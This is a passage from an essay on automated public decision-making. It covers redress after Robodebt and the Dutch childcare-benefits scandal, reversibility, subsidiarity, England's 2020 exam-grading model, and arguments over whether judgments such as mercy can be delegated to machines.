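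Even then, the compensation might have counted as income and reduced recipients' benefits. The government promised a law to exempt it from tax and income tests, with payments due before the end of 2026, as AAP News reported in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed that law in September, according to OPAX's parliamentary record, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

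### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded back large sums that the parents had already spent. *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) describes the finance ministry's recovery programme. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had registered and the programme had recognised 43,753 of them as victims.

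Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. Under the payment formula, parents receive material damages equal to a quarter of the amount they wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. The average award is about €40,400, but roughly three in five parents received only the minimum. That flat sum was not closely matched to their individual losses, although parents can claim further damages separately.

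The programme has made errors of its own. About 14,740 parents, a third of those it eventually recognised, failed to establish their case at a quick first test and succeeded only at a full assessment. The Ministerie van Financiën explains that the full assessment allowed more time, more information and more room for parents to tell their story. By the end of 2025, people had lodged 19,903 objections against the programme's decisions, of which 11,200 had reached an outcome.

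Much of the difficulty comes from the decision's effects on people's other finances. The authorities had deducted the supposed debts from parents' other benefits, parents had fallen behind with private creditors, and some had gone bankrupt. The programme has paid €78.3 million towards the debts of parents in formal debt-restructuring schemes. Parents can also reclaim some arrears that they paid off after receiving compensation, but generally not arrears they paid off before then.

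In October 2026 the budget for redress in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent, though the money also pays for staff, debts, and help for children and former partners. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, wants to finish by the end of 2027 but told the broadcaster that financial compensation does not complete people's emotional recovery. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling most claims for further damages was closing about 300 a month and needed to close at least 675. Four in five parents choose this foundation over the ministry's own online desk, even though the desk is about three times as fast, perhaps because they distrust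 the ministry or want someone to hear their story. By mid-October the programme was expected to miss its deadline, and a year's delay would cost some €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

The state may also owe money to people it never made a decision about. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one affected mother after it had reclaimed benefits from her over eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the rules the state broke in dealing with the mother protect parents who apply for benefits, so breaking them did not automatically make it liable to her children. The court held it liable because the children depended on the family's income, the state could foresee severe hardship,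 and it had a separate duty to take the children's interests into account. The court called the case exceptional and said the ruling does not cover all children in the affair.

It has not yet worked out what these children lost. It would have to estimate how their lives would have gone with enough money at home, which no case file records. On 3 December, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

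### Finality and third parties

One objection to making decisions reversible is that people need them to be final. A claimant who has received €12,000 over a year will have spent it, and she can't plan her life if the agency may ask for it back at any time. The Robodebt and Dutch recovery scandals support this objection, because both were themselves reversals in which the state reopened payments it had already made.

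An agency's power to reopen a decision to a person's disadvantage should expire fairly soon, except where the agency can prove fraud, because it can absorb a mistaken payment far more easily than the person can repay one. The person should have longer to challenge a decision, since she may take years to discover what went wrong.

The time a person has to contest a decision can't be unlimited, since records disappear and money set aside for old claims can't help anyone else. Dutch parents had until the end of 2023 to register unless they had a good excuse for being late, and by the end of 2025 the programme had received 705 objections about lateness. But a strict rule of finality would have left Robodebt's victims with a settlement reached before the royal commission's findings. Reopening that settlement has led to more litigation. In August 2026 the company that financed the class action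 went to an appeals court over its own share, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

Reversal can also wrong third parties. If a faulty filter rejects the best applicant for a job and the employer hires someone else, dismissing the new employee to make room for the applicant would harm a person who did nothing wrong. So would evicting the tenant who now lives in a claimant's old flat. Offering money or the next vacancy is fairer, though it is a less complete remedy. Where a decision takes something from one person and gives it to another, a short pause before the transfer may achieve more than any later remedy. An employer could give rejected applicants a week to correct their data before it signs a contract.

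Third parties are harmed less when a public agency restores a benefit, because taxpayers share the cost and nobody loses a home or a job. Delay is therefore harder to excuse.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Some decisions can't be usefully reversed. A court can overturn a deportation order after the person has been killed in the country she was sent to, and a hospital can admit that it gave a donated kidney to the wrong patient. When checking afterwards can't help, any check has to happen before the decision is carried out, and many people conclude that a human should decide.

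Under the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), reversibility helps set a system's impact level, which determines when the system must allow for human intervention. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's proposal to offer human review when consequences are irreversible rests on similar reasoning.

But irreversibility only shows that someone should look for errors before the decision takes effect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 irreversible refusals are wrong. An official who interviews each person might catch 30 of them, but one who sees only a score and confirms it will catch none, and her signature may make everyone else less careful. An automated notice could catch more than she does by telling people what the agency believes and giving them two weeks to reply. The benefit claimant could then send her insurer's letter before she missed a payment.

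Sometimes there is no time to hear challenges before a decision takes effect. A donated kidney lasts only a day or two outside the body, so delay could waste it. Patients can still check their records while on the waiting list, and doctors and patients can dispute the ranking rule before any particular kidney arrives. A surgeon can also refuse an allocation that looks wrong, but can't hold a hearing for everyone on the list.

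A rule that a human must decide therefore needs a further reason. One possible reason is that officials catch errors that other checks miss, which matters more when nobody can repair the errors later. Another is that a machine should never make such a judgment, however accurate it is, but that objection could also apply to decisions that are easy to undo.

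## Deciding at the lowest competent level

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest competent level, whereas contestability and reversibility apply after a decision has been made. The main texts on subsidiarity differ on what "lowest" and "competent" mean, and whether the principle rules out a national fraud model depends on both definitions.

### From guilds to the European Union

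The classic statement of subsidiarity is in *Quadragesimo Anno* (Pius XI, 1931), an encyclical, or formal papal teaching letter. Pius XI thought that guilds and similar associations had collapsed and left almost nothing between the individual and the state, which had taken on their work and was overwhelmed by it. In paragraph 79 he calls it gravely wrong to take from individuals what they can do for themselves and give it to the community, and likewise unjust to assign to a higher association what a lower one can do. He says higher bodies should help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". He concedes that changed conditions have put many tasks beyond small associations, and in paragraph 80 he leaves the state the work that only it can do, including supervising and restraining the groups below it.

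Pius had no noun for this principle. According to Philosophy Now's *Subsidiarity* (1993), the word "subsidiarity" first appeared in a German translation published the same year as the encyclical and entered English in 1936. The lower bodies he had in mind were mostly associations that people form themselves, so a local benefits office, which belongs to the state, is not an obvious example.

The EU adopted the principle to limit its own power. Article 5(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* covers areas in which the EU shares power with its member states. The EU may act there only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the proposal's aim nationally, regionally or locally, and the EU can achieve it better because of the proposal's scale or effects.

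The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal defines subsidiarity more loosely in *Survey Article* (1998). Tasks stay with the lower level unless moving them up would be more efficient or effective. The difference matters a great deal for automated decisions. Suppose the agreed standard is to judge at least 95% of suspected frauds correctly. If the local office gets 96% right and a national model gets 98%, Føllesdal's definition moves the decision to the model. The Treaty's tests, applied here, leave it with the local office because the office meets the standard. If the office gets only 90% right and the model 85%, the office fails the standard but keeps the decision under both approaches, because the model would do worse.

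Føllesdal also compares rival justifications for subsidiarity. Catholic thinkers hold that people flourish by acting for themselves and with those near them. The American confederalists feared tyranny by a strong central government. Economists argue that local governments know local needs better, and would move a task to a higher level of government mainly when its effects spill over into other places. A ministry with good databases may now know as much about a claimant as her town does, which weakens the economists' argument. But the same databases also give people more reason to fear central power.

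### What counts as a lower level

The most literal reading of subsidiarity concerns the levels of a state or an organisation. A town's benefits office, for example, should decide whether to stop a payment unless there is good reason to involve the ministry. One such reason is that someone may be claiming the same benefit in two towns. Neither town can detect this from its own files, but the ministry can find it by comparing records nationally. Once the ministry has told the towns about the match, either can investigate and stop the payment. The Treaty's tests, applied by analogy, therefore justify a national search but leave the decision to the towns.

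Subsidiarity can also mean deciding close to the person affected. In *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, Da Silva and Weinstock describe a presumption that final authority belongs to whoever is closest to the decision or to the people subject to it. They note that most definitions also require this decision-maker to be capable of handling the matter. The closest decision-maker may be a caseworker, a teacher or a doctor, and for some decisions it is the affected person.

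A decision can be made locally without any contact with the person it affects. If a town buys a fraud model and lets it stop payments, the decision stays at the town's level, but nobody who has met the claimant makes it. A ministry official 300 kilometres away who phones the claimant to ask about an insurance payout has much closer contact with her.

Dutch data-protection lawyers use "subsidiarity" in another sense. For them, it means that an organisation may use personal data only if it can't reasonably achieve its purpose in a way that intrudes less on people. By extension, an agency should automate a decision only if less intrusive means would not be enough. This is a test of necessity, related to the dispute over when automation is "necessary" under the GDPR, and not a test of which level should decide. It can even favour automation over a local official, since comparing a claimant's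 declared income with her tax record probably intrudes less than a home visit to check whether she lives alone. An agency might also show that nothing less intrusive than its model would work and still have no reason to run the model centrally.

### How automation moves discretion upward

Automation can centralise decisions without anyone intending it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, trace how this happened to Dutch student grants. Officials used to decide each application themselves. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only supported this work, for instance by storing data and printing the officials' decisions. But to automate one step, the department had to standardise the steps before it, which left officials with fewer and fewer choices. By the early 1980s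 they could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A human assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

Dutch speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, police could let a speeding driver off with a warning. If a driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor looked at the circumstances and could reduce it or drop the case, and after that a judge could consider the case. Then the government moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and set up a central collection agency. Now a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. The new law removed the chance of a reduced fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing.

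Bovens and Zouridis call the old kind of agency a street-level bureaucracy, because the officials who met the public had real discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through software that guides or makes most decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, humans handle individual cases only when somebody complains, and the key staff are the system's designers.

Discretion passes to the system's designers, who have to define terms that the law leaves vague and decide how to link one database to another. The student-grant system, for example, contained an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every case rather than just one caseworker's. Ferrari Zumbini argued that automation makes authorities exercise discretion in advance. Bovens and Zouridis add that it is exercised by different people,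 who never meet a claimant and may not think of themselves as making policy. They therefore want parliament to review how agencies translate laws into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees.

They also propose hardship clauses, which let officials depart from the programmed result in exceptional cases, and a guarantee that staff will assess a person's situation on request. Both return some discretion to a lower level, but only people who know to ask will benefit.

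Their study covers large agencies that handle thousands of standardised cases and explicitly excludes teachers, health workers and judges. Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) later applied the idea to organisations that use data science to decide where to intervene.

### Technology companies as the highest level

Private firms now exercise some of this discretion. A council that licenses a fraud model from a software firm may have no more say over the model's definitions than the claimant does. If 300 councils license the same model, each is formally a local decision-maker, but they all apply the same choices, which the firm made.

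Pope Leo XIV addresses this kind of power in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Holy See released on 25 May 2026. The encyclical extends Catholic social teaching to artificial intelligence (Catholic World Report, *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). It starts from principles that include subsidiarity, the common good, solidarity and social justice, according to a summary by the Vatican department responsible for social questions (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *Magnifica Humanitas*). An earlier Vatican document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, used subsidiarity to argue for spreading regulatory decisions across several levels of society.

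Leo discusses subsidiarity in paragraphs 68–72 and 108–109. Pius worried about a state that absorbed everything below it, but in Leo's discussion the highest level is the technology companies. Leo concludes that subsidiarity requires transparency, participation and avenues for recourse. "Recourse" here means somewhere to take a complaint, so it is closer to contestability than to advice on how to qualify next time.

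Once a council has dismissed the caseworkers who used to do the job, it can't easily cancel its contract with the company, and the company's choices then bind claimants about as firmly as a ministry's would. This is true even though the company has no authority over the council and therefore might not seem to count as a higher level.

More seriously, these requirements don't move the decision to a lower level. A firm could publish its model, consult claimants and answer every complaint, and still decide who loses a benefit in 300 towns. Those are good practices for a powerful body, but they overlap heavily with contestability, and the older principle of subsidiarity required more. A firm would come closer to meeting it by letting each council see the cut-off of 0.80 and change it, say to 0.90, because the council would then decide for itself how bad it is to stop an honest claimant's money.

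### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, England accidentally ran a large test of central against local judgment. In March, the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which largely determine which university an 18-year-old can attend. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding the exams with social distancing, but ministers told it to produce calculated grades with a distribution similar to that of earlier years.

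For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have got and ranked the students. Ofqual then used a model to standardise the grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that the model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject. It used the school's past results in that subject and adjusted for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' students.

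Suppose a teacher gives As to six of a school's 20 chemistry students, but the model predicts only three. The three students she ranked highest keep their As, and the next three drop to a B. Their essays, mock exams and coursework play no part in this step.

The results came out on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades submitted by teachers, about 281,000 out of 718,276, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered. Most changes were of a single grade, which can be enough for a student to lose a university place.

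Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past ones, because no statistical model could predict such small groups reliably. About 8% of private schools' entries came from these groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for students aged 16 to 18. The share of grades at A or above rose from 2019 by 5.4 percentage points at private schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges.

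Ofqual withdrew the model's grades on 17 August, four days after publishing them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had already gone back to teachers' grades (Tes, 2020). Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor (2020), apologised for causing "real anguish", damaging public confidence, and expecting schools to appeal against wrong grades as they prepared to reopen. In a statement reposted by Heart of the South West LEP (2020), a regional business partnership, the government blamed "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" and anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated.

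Every student then received whichever was higher, the teacher's grade or the model's. For 97.8% of entries this was the teacher's. Grades rose sharply as a result:

| Share of A-level grades at A or above | 2019 exams | Model's grades, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schools and colleges | 25.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Private schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

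Critics had attacked the model for favouring private schools. Private schools' lead over sixth-form colleges widened from 21.4 points to 26.7 under the model, and to 28.9 under the teachers' grades that replaced it. According to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Taylor told MPs that standardising had reduced private schools' advantage, which was true compared with the teachers' grades.

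### The argument for leaving grades to teachers

An argument from subsidiarity against the model might run like this:

1. A decision belongs at the lowest level competent to make it.
2. Teachers were competent to judge what grades their students would have got.
3. Nothing about the scale or effects of grading required a higher level to decide.
4. The model replaced the teachers' decisions when it could have supported them.
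5. The grades should therefore have stayed with the teachers.

Whether teachers were competent depended on the task. Ofqual cites research showing that people are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, and that teachers tend to predict too high. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day.

Even perfect judgment by teachers would have pushed grades up. Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would get a B. But Ofqual asked teachers for each student's most likely grade, so a teacher who judged perfectly would give all 1,000 an A.

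The model was meant partly to remove those extra 200 As, but removing them can make individual grades less accurate. If all 1,000 students get an A, about 800 of the grades match what the exams would have produced. Suppose the model lowers 200 students to a B without any information about who would have had a bad day. Only 40 of those Bs are right, along with 640 of the remaining 800 As, for a total of 680. The national results now look normal, but 120 more students have the wrong grade. Teachers' rankings would have made the model more accurate than this to the extent that they identified the weaker students. Still, the level best at keeping national standards steady may not be the best at judging a particular student.

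The argument's weakest claim is that scale and effects didn't matter. Universities use grades to choose between students from different schools, so if one school's teachers grade generously and another's grade strictly, the strict school's students lose places they deserved. Ofqual gave this problem as its main reason for standardising, and no single school could have fixed it. Under the Treaty's tests, a higher level could probably act here.

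Ofqual's conduct is harder to defend. It could have used the two months between schools' submissions and results day to ask schools to explain unusual grades. One obvious group to ask about was high-achieving students at schools with poor past results, whom the model was almost certain to mark down. An MP on the committee estimated that they made up about 0.2% of young people, which would be about 550 A-level students, and asked why Ofqual hadn't asked schools to identify them. Taylor replied that a valid decision about them required human judgment and therefore an appeal. Ofqual had planned to tell likely candidates on results day that they had a good case for appeal. By then they would already have seen the wrong grade, and some might have lost a university place.

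The argument therefore supports a division of labour, rather than giving teachers the last word. Teachers would judge and rank their own students, the regulator would compare schools, and someone would ask the teacher before lowering a grade that looks odd. The model's withdrawal is weak evidence that teachers were right, because nobody sat the exams, so the true grades are unknown, and few students had reason to complain when they kept the higher of two grades. Taylor thought the "fundamental mistake" was believing that the public would ever accept such a system.

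### Different offices, different answers

Local decisions can treat like cases differently. Bovens and Zouridis describe Dutch officials who gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In another case, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The student might have got the money if the head had not seen the car.

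Central rules can be arbitrary too, because they treat different cases alike. A driver fined where the sign was missing pays the same as one who ignored a visible sign. Two offices may also have good reason to reach different results in cases that look identical on a form, if one knows that its claimant's "income" was an insurance payout. Different results are unfair when offices apply different standards to the same facts. A higher level can prevent much of this unfairness by setting the standard and publishing past decisions, while local staff find out the facts.

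Uniformity matters most when people compete for the same thing. A student with an inflated A can take a university place from another student, but a town that pays a benefit too readily doesn't leave less for claimants in the next town, at least if the budget isn't fixed. The case for central control is therefore weaker for benefits than it was for exam grades.

### Local prejudice

Research on teachers gives some support to the worry that a caseworker may dislike the claimant, or people like her. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, describe a study by Burgess and Greaves that compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds with externally marked tests. Teachers gave lower grades to black pupils, pupils from families poor enough to qualify for free school meals, and pupils with special educational needs. Other studies differ on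 the direction of the effects, most of which are small. In university applications, for example, teachers were more likely to overpredict the grades of black and Asian students.

Stratton and colleagues compared teachers' 2020 grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but their relationship to students' backgrounds had barely changed. This suggests that teachers' grading introduced little new bias, though it can't rule out prejudice against particular students or bias that the exams already shared.

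Central systems can preserve local prejudice, because they often rely on local judgments. Ofqual's model took the teachers' rankings as given, so a teacher who ranked a student too low out of dislike could still lower his grade, and the model made this harder to see. Central systems can also spread prejudice of their own, as the Dutch childcare-benefit model did when it used citizenship to score parents. But an auditor can test one national model more easily than thousands of caseworkers.

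A better answer to local prejudice is that subsidiarity never required higher levels to stand aside. An article from E-International Relations distinguishes a negative duty not to intervene from above without need from a positive duty to act when the lower level can't succeed alone. An office that can't treat claimants fairly fails at part of its job. Føllesdal, in his later book *Subsidiarity*, likewise describes the principle as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the local, and reports the charge that in international law it shields wicked regimes from interference. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle*, conclude that appeals to subsidiarity alone don't fully resolve disputes such as those over human rights.

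Subsidiarity is therefore safe only if local decision-makers can be overruled. This conflicts with Da Silva and Weinstock's definition, in which final authority means that no other body may substitute its own decision. If a town's office had such authority, a claimant could not appeal to anyone outside it. It makes more sense to let the local office decide first and give an independent body the final decision if the claimant challenges the result.

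### When the machine is more competent

If a central model becomes more accurate than any caseworker, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest competent level may seem to assign them to the model. Some evidence already favours automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too much. Keeping a caseworker with incomplete software support might therefore produce worse decisions than either removing her or giving her full support.

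The Treaty's tests provide part of the answer, because a small lead in accuracy does not justify taking a decision away from a local office that is good enough. But a gap of two percentage points means that two more people in every hundred are treated wrongly, and they may not care that their local office met the standard.

What the model is more accurate about also matters. The exam model was good at reproducing national results. In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, it placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but that is a wide margin when one grade decides a university place. A fraud model may likewise be more accurate than caseworkers on the records it holds but lack the information in the insurer's letter. This advantage of local staff is shrinking, though, because a language model can now be used to request the letter from her.

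Another problem with the objection is that a model's greater accuracy is a reason to use it but doesn't settle who should control it. The ministry could run it for the whole country, or it could give the model to every town and let each one set the cut-off, add facts and overrule the result. Towns that overruled it badly would lose some of its accuracy, so the ministry should check how their decisions turn out.

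The choice between these arrangements depends on why one wants subsidiarity. Someone who wants it because local people know more has little reason to resist a central model that makes more accurate decisions than they do, but someone who fears concentrated power should object to a ministry or company controlling every decision, however accurate its model is. Pius's concern that people should do what they can for themselves applies mainly to the claimant and her community, who can correct her records and help set the rules. It does less to protect the caseworker's job. If a town ran an accurate model on terms its residents had agreed to, and could overrule it, subsidiarity would give a claimant little reason to insist that a human decide her case.

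## Arguments that some judgments may not be delegated to machines

A claimant may want a person to decide whether she loses her benefit, even if her town's model is accurate and residents agreed to the terms of its use. She then needs an argument that doesn't depend on which office controls the model or how often it makes mistakes. Several such arguments conclude that the judgment is "non-delegable", but people use that word for three different claims.

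### What "non-delegable" can mean

Some acts can't be delegated. If a man insults his sister, his assistant can write an apology and a courier can deliver it, but if he doesn't mean it, nobody has apologised. Even if the assistant says that she is sorry too, he still hasn't apologised.

In other cases somebody else could perform the act, perhaps better, but has no right to. Administrative lawyers have a maxim for this, *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate). If parliament gives a board the power to revoke taxi licences, the board can't pass the power to its secretary, because parliament chose the board. The maxim is only a presumption, and the law can set it aside. English courts have accepted since the Carltona case of 1943 that officials may decide in a minister's name, since no minister could decide everything in person. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 goes further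 and lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. Where parliament has authorised the machine, a claimant therefore can't rely on the maxim and has to argue that parliament was wrong to authorise it.

Lawyers also speak of a "non-delegable duty", under which someone can delegate the work but remains responsible for how it is done. A school may hire a firm to teach swimming, but if the firm's lifeguard is careless and a pupil nearly drowns, the school can be liable as if the lifeguard were its own employee. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's rule that operators can't disown automated decisions has the same structure.

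Here, a judgment is non-delegable if an authority may not hand it to a machine even when the machine could make it well and the authority would stay responsible. The five arguments below are meant to show that such judgments exist. Some owe much of their appeal to acts like apologies, and some may prove only that somebody must stay responsible.

### Seeing the particular case

The oldest argument comes from Aristotle. Laws are general, but some matters don't fit any general statement, so lawmakers provide for the usual case and accept that the law will sometimes go wrong. Equity corrects it when it does. Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, compares an equitable decree to the lead ruler that builders on the island of Lesbos used, which bent to the outline of each stone. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

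1. Every general rule gives the wrong result in some cases that its makers did not foresee.
2. Justice requires someone to notice those cases and decide them on their own merits.
3. A machine can only apply generalisations drawn from other cases.
4. So an authority may not leave decisions about people to a machine.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its merits without comparing it to earlier ones. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), explains why better models don't solve the problem. Even models built to meet a standard called individual fairness, under which people who are similar in the relevant respects get similar results, give the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features. If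 two claimants have matching files that each show an unexplained payment of €6,000, they will get the same score, even if one payment came from an insurer and the other from undeclared work.

In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) makes a similar complaint about courts, arguing that the law has traditionally tried to get as close as it can to the individual, whereas a predictive algorithm's authority rests on facts about a population.

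The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts that anyone judges people without generalising. His draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) begins with Betty Smith, whom a bus forced off a Massachusetts road one night in 1941. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run buses on that route. The courts accepted that the odds somewhat favoured her but rejected her claim because they wanted "direct" evidence that the bus belonged to the company. Schauer sees the difficulty as one of generalisation, and adds that seemingly direct observation involves generalisation too, in a passage that Data Responsibly quotes in its teaching slides. If Smith had read the company's name on the bus, a jury would have believed her because people who read a name on a bus are usually right. A caseworker who accepts an insurer's letter likewise relies on the fact that such letters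 are usually genuine.

Schauer also thinks that generalising openly often works better. According to a review of his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, he argues that formulas predict reoffending better than individual assessments, and that equity, as a branch of law, proved so arbitrary that it had to return to rules.

Human decisions about bail in Texas support some of this. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22,361 cases that magistrates decided in Harris County. After hearing from a prosecutor and a public defender, a magistrate recommends either a personal bond, which lets the defendant go, or an amount of bail that the defendant must pay to be released. The paper uses small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending cases, to try to reproduce the decisions of 21 magistrates.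 Excluding the cases that no good tree could explain, the trees matched 75% to 100% of each magistrate's decisions. But magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so a rule of always refusing would also have matched their decisions fairly well.

The differences between magistrates are more troubling for the argument. A magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or under. A young defendant's freedom can therefore depend on which magistrate is sitting that day, whereas Aristotle wanted decisions to fit the case.

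Yet the same study gives the argument some support. Between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions did not fit any good decision tree. The researchers read the records for a sample of these, and every one involved an error in the data or form, charges in another county that the dataset lacked, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the data omitted. People who search a hearing record for something unusual will often find it, so this doesn't prove that the details caused the decisions. But it is what we would expect if magistrates mostly follow rough rules and depart from them when they learn something missing from the data. Manchanda and colleagues don't want to replace judges, partly because they think defendants will always need a person when the data is wrong or the circumstances are exceptional.

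A defender of individual justice can therefore drop the claim that people judge without generalising, and require only that whoever decides be able to take account of a relevant fact that nobody planned for. A score computed from fixed fields fails this test, and so does a caseworker who sees only the score. But a language model that can ask where the €6,000 came from and read the insurer's reply might pass it. If so, the argument rules out only some machines, and it also rules out some officials.

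Reserving human judgment for difficult cases may also distribute it unequally, a problem Binns raises. If caseworkers review only disputed scores, individual justice goes only to claimants who know how to dispute them.

### Judgment, calculation and mercy

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. It disturbed him that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* adds in paragraphs 99 and 102 that machines lack mercy and the hope that people can change. Together these ideas suggest the following argument:

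1. Some decisions about people call for judgment, including mercy and the hope that a person will change.
2. Machines calculate, and calculation is not judgment, mercy or hope.
3. Nobody may hand a task to something that is unable to perform it.
4. So nobody may hand these decisions to machines.

Suppose a claimant hid €3,000 of earnings two years ago, has admitted it and is paying it back. The agency can end her benefit permanently or let her keep it. A model might estimate a 30% chance that she will cheat again. An official could accept that figure and still decide to trust her, perhaps because being trusted might help her change.

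It is no longer plausible that machines can't reach lenient decisions or give sensible reasons for them. In 1976 it was reasonable to think that no computer could handle a case like hers. By late 2026 a language model can read her file, identify the admission and the repayments, ask her what has changed, and write a decision explaining why she should have another chance. Developers have built AI arbitrators that write reasoned opinions on whole disputes. A model also doesn't have to assume that people stay the same. If old offences predict little about the present, a model can learn that from the data, and its designers can tell it to give people the benefit of the doubt.

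One reply is that the model feels nothing and only writes what a merciful person would write. But an official may also grant a second chance without feeling anything, because the guidance recommends it. If her decision is acceptable, the lack of feeling can't be what makes the model's decision wrong.

Weizenbaum gave a better reply, granting that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry but objecting that they would do so on grounds no human being should accept. His objection is about standing, meaning whether someone or something is entitled to make a judgment, whatever its abilities. A stranger who guesses the right punishment for somebody else's child is still not entitled to impose it. Unlike claims about incapacity, claims about standing don't get weaker with each new model.

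In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) hold that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, suggests why. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules can't fully explain it. The summary concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, a much weaker claim than impossibility.

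Suppose the agency lets a model cancel some claimants' debts. If the model cancels the debt of every claimant who is seriously ill, the next seriously ill claimant can demand the same, and the agency has adopted a more generous rule. If the model cancels debts at random, the agency is running a lottery. Neither the rule nor the lottery looks like mercy, but an official has the same problem. If she forgives one sick claimant's debt and collects another's, the second claimant will ask why. She can either give a reason, which will then apply to other people, or admit that she has none.

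A merciful person may have something to give up, but a machine has nothing, because nothing is due to it. Aristotle's equitable person, for example, takes less than his due even when the law is on his side. The victim of a mugging can also forgive the mugger in a way that no court can. In such cases mercy is like an apology, because it has to come from a particular person.

Yet most officials aren't in the victim's position either. The €3,000 belonged to the public, and a caseworker may waive it because the public, through parliament, has authorised her. If she needs only that authority, it is hard to see why parliament couldn't give it to a machine. The argument from mercy has more force when a decision expresses a community's attitude to someone who has wronged it, as a pardon or a criminal sentence does. Much of a pardon's value lies in who grants it, whereas a claimant in debt mainly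 wants the debt cancelled.

### Someone to answer for it

In paragraphs 103–105 the encyclical turns to responsibility: someone has to own the judgment. This gives an argument that applies to harsh and lenient decisions alike:

1. People who suffer a serious decision are entitled to an answer from someone who made it and can take the blame for it.
2. A machine cannot take the blame for anything.
3. So if a machine makes the decision, nobody who made it can answer for it.
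4. So a person must make serious decisions.

One objection is that the controller can answer for its tools. A haulage firm answers for its lorries' brakes, and its responsibility doesn't depend on whether brakes can feel guilt. The benefits agency chose the model and the cut-off of 0.80, and can switch the model off. The legal systems that Ferrari Zumbini compared largely take this view. Ministers also answer for thousands of decisions by civil servants they have never met. If that is acceptable, the first premise is too strong, because it is enough that someone answers for a decision, whether or not that person made it.

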